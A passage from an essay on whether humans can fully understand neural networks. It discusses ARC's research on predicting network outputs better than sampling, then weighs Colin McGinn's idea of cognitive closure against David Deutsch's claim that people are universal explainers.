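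The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards a more practical aim. Its *Competing with sampling* describes how in 2025 it began trying to predict a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, describes the conjecture behind it, the "matching sampling principle". It holds that for anything researchers can estimate by running a network on random inputs, a method that uses the network's structure should do at least as well. For instance, someone who understands a pizza network with only one circle can work out which sums it will get wrong without trying any. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the search for such explanations "an ambitious bet".

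Even if ARC wins the bet, people may not be able to understand the results. The advice in the original conjecture only has to pass a check by a computer program, as the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples did. Even if the conjecture is true and the advice exists, there may be no quick way to find it. Global intelligibility would also require the reasons to be short enough for people to learn and to use concepts people can grasp.

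### Closed minds and universal explainers

Philosophers have long asked whether people can grasp every concept. Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to something, meaning that the ways it forms concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. A rat cannot understand some things that a monkey can, and a monkey cannot understand electrons. McGinn saw no reason to think humans are an exception, and he thought they were closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. People can observe their experiences through introspection and brains through perception, but they cannot observe what connects the two in either way.

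His comparison with animals makes some limit on human understanding plausible, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Monkeys also lack mathematics, writing and any way to build on the work of earlier monkeys. His argument about consciousness is also hard to apply to a network's algorithm. Researchers can measure and change every activation and watch what happens, so nothing about the calculation is hidden from them in the way he thought the link between brain and experience was. Applying his view to AI would require finding alien concepts in those activations.

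The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, he starts from the fact that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and he adds that people with pencils and machines can carry out the same calculations. He argues that only a lack of speed or memory could prevent people from understanding a more advanced mind's explanation, and that technology can supply more of both. He thinks that claiming some explanation would still be out of reach amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation.

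Deutsch infers what people can understand from what they can execute, but the man in the Chinese Room executes instructions without understanding Chinese. Deutsch can reply that people also guess at explanations and criticise them, and that nobody has found a limit to what they can understand this way. However, this does not prove that there is no limit.
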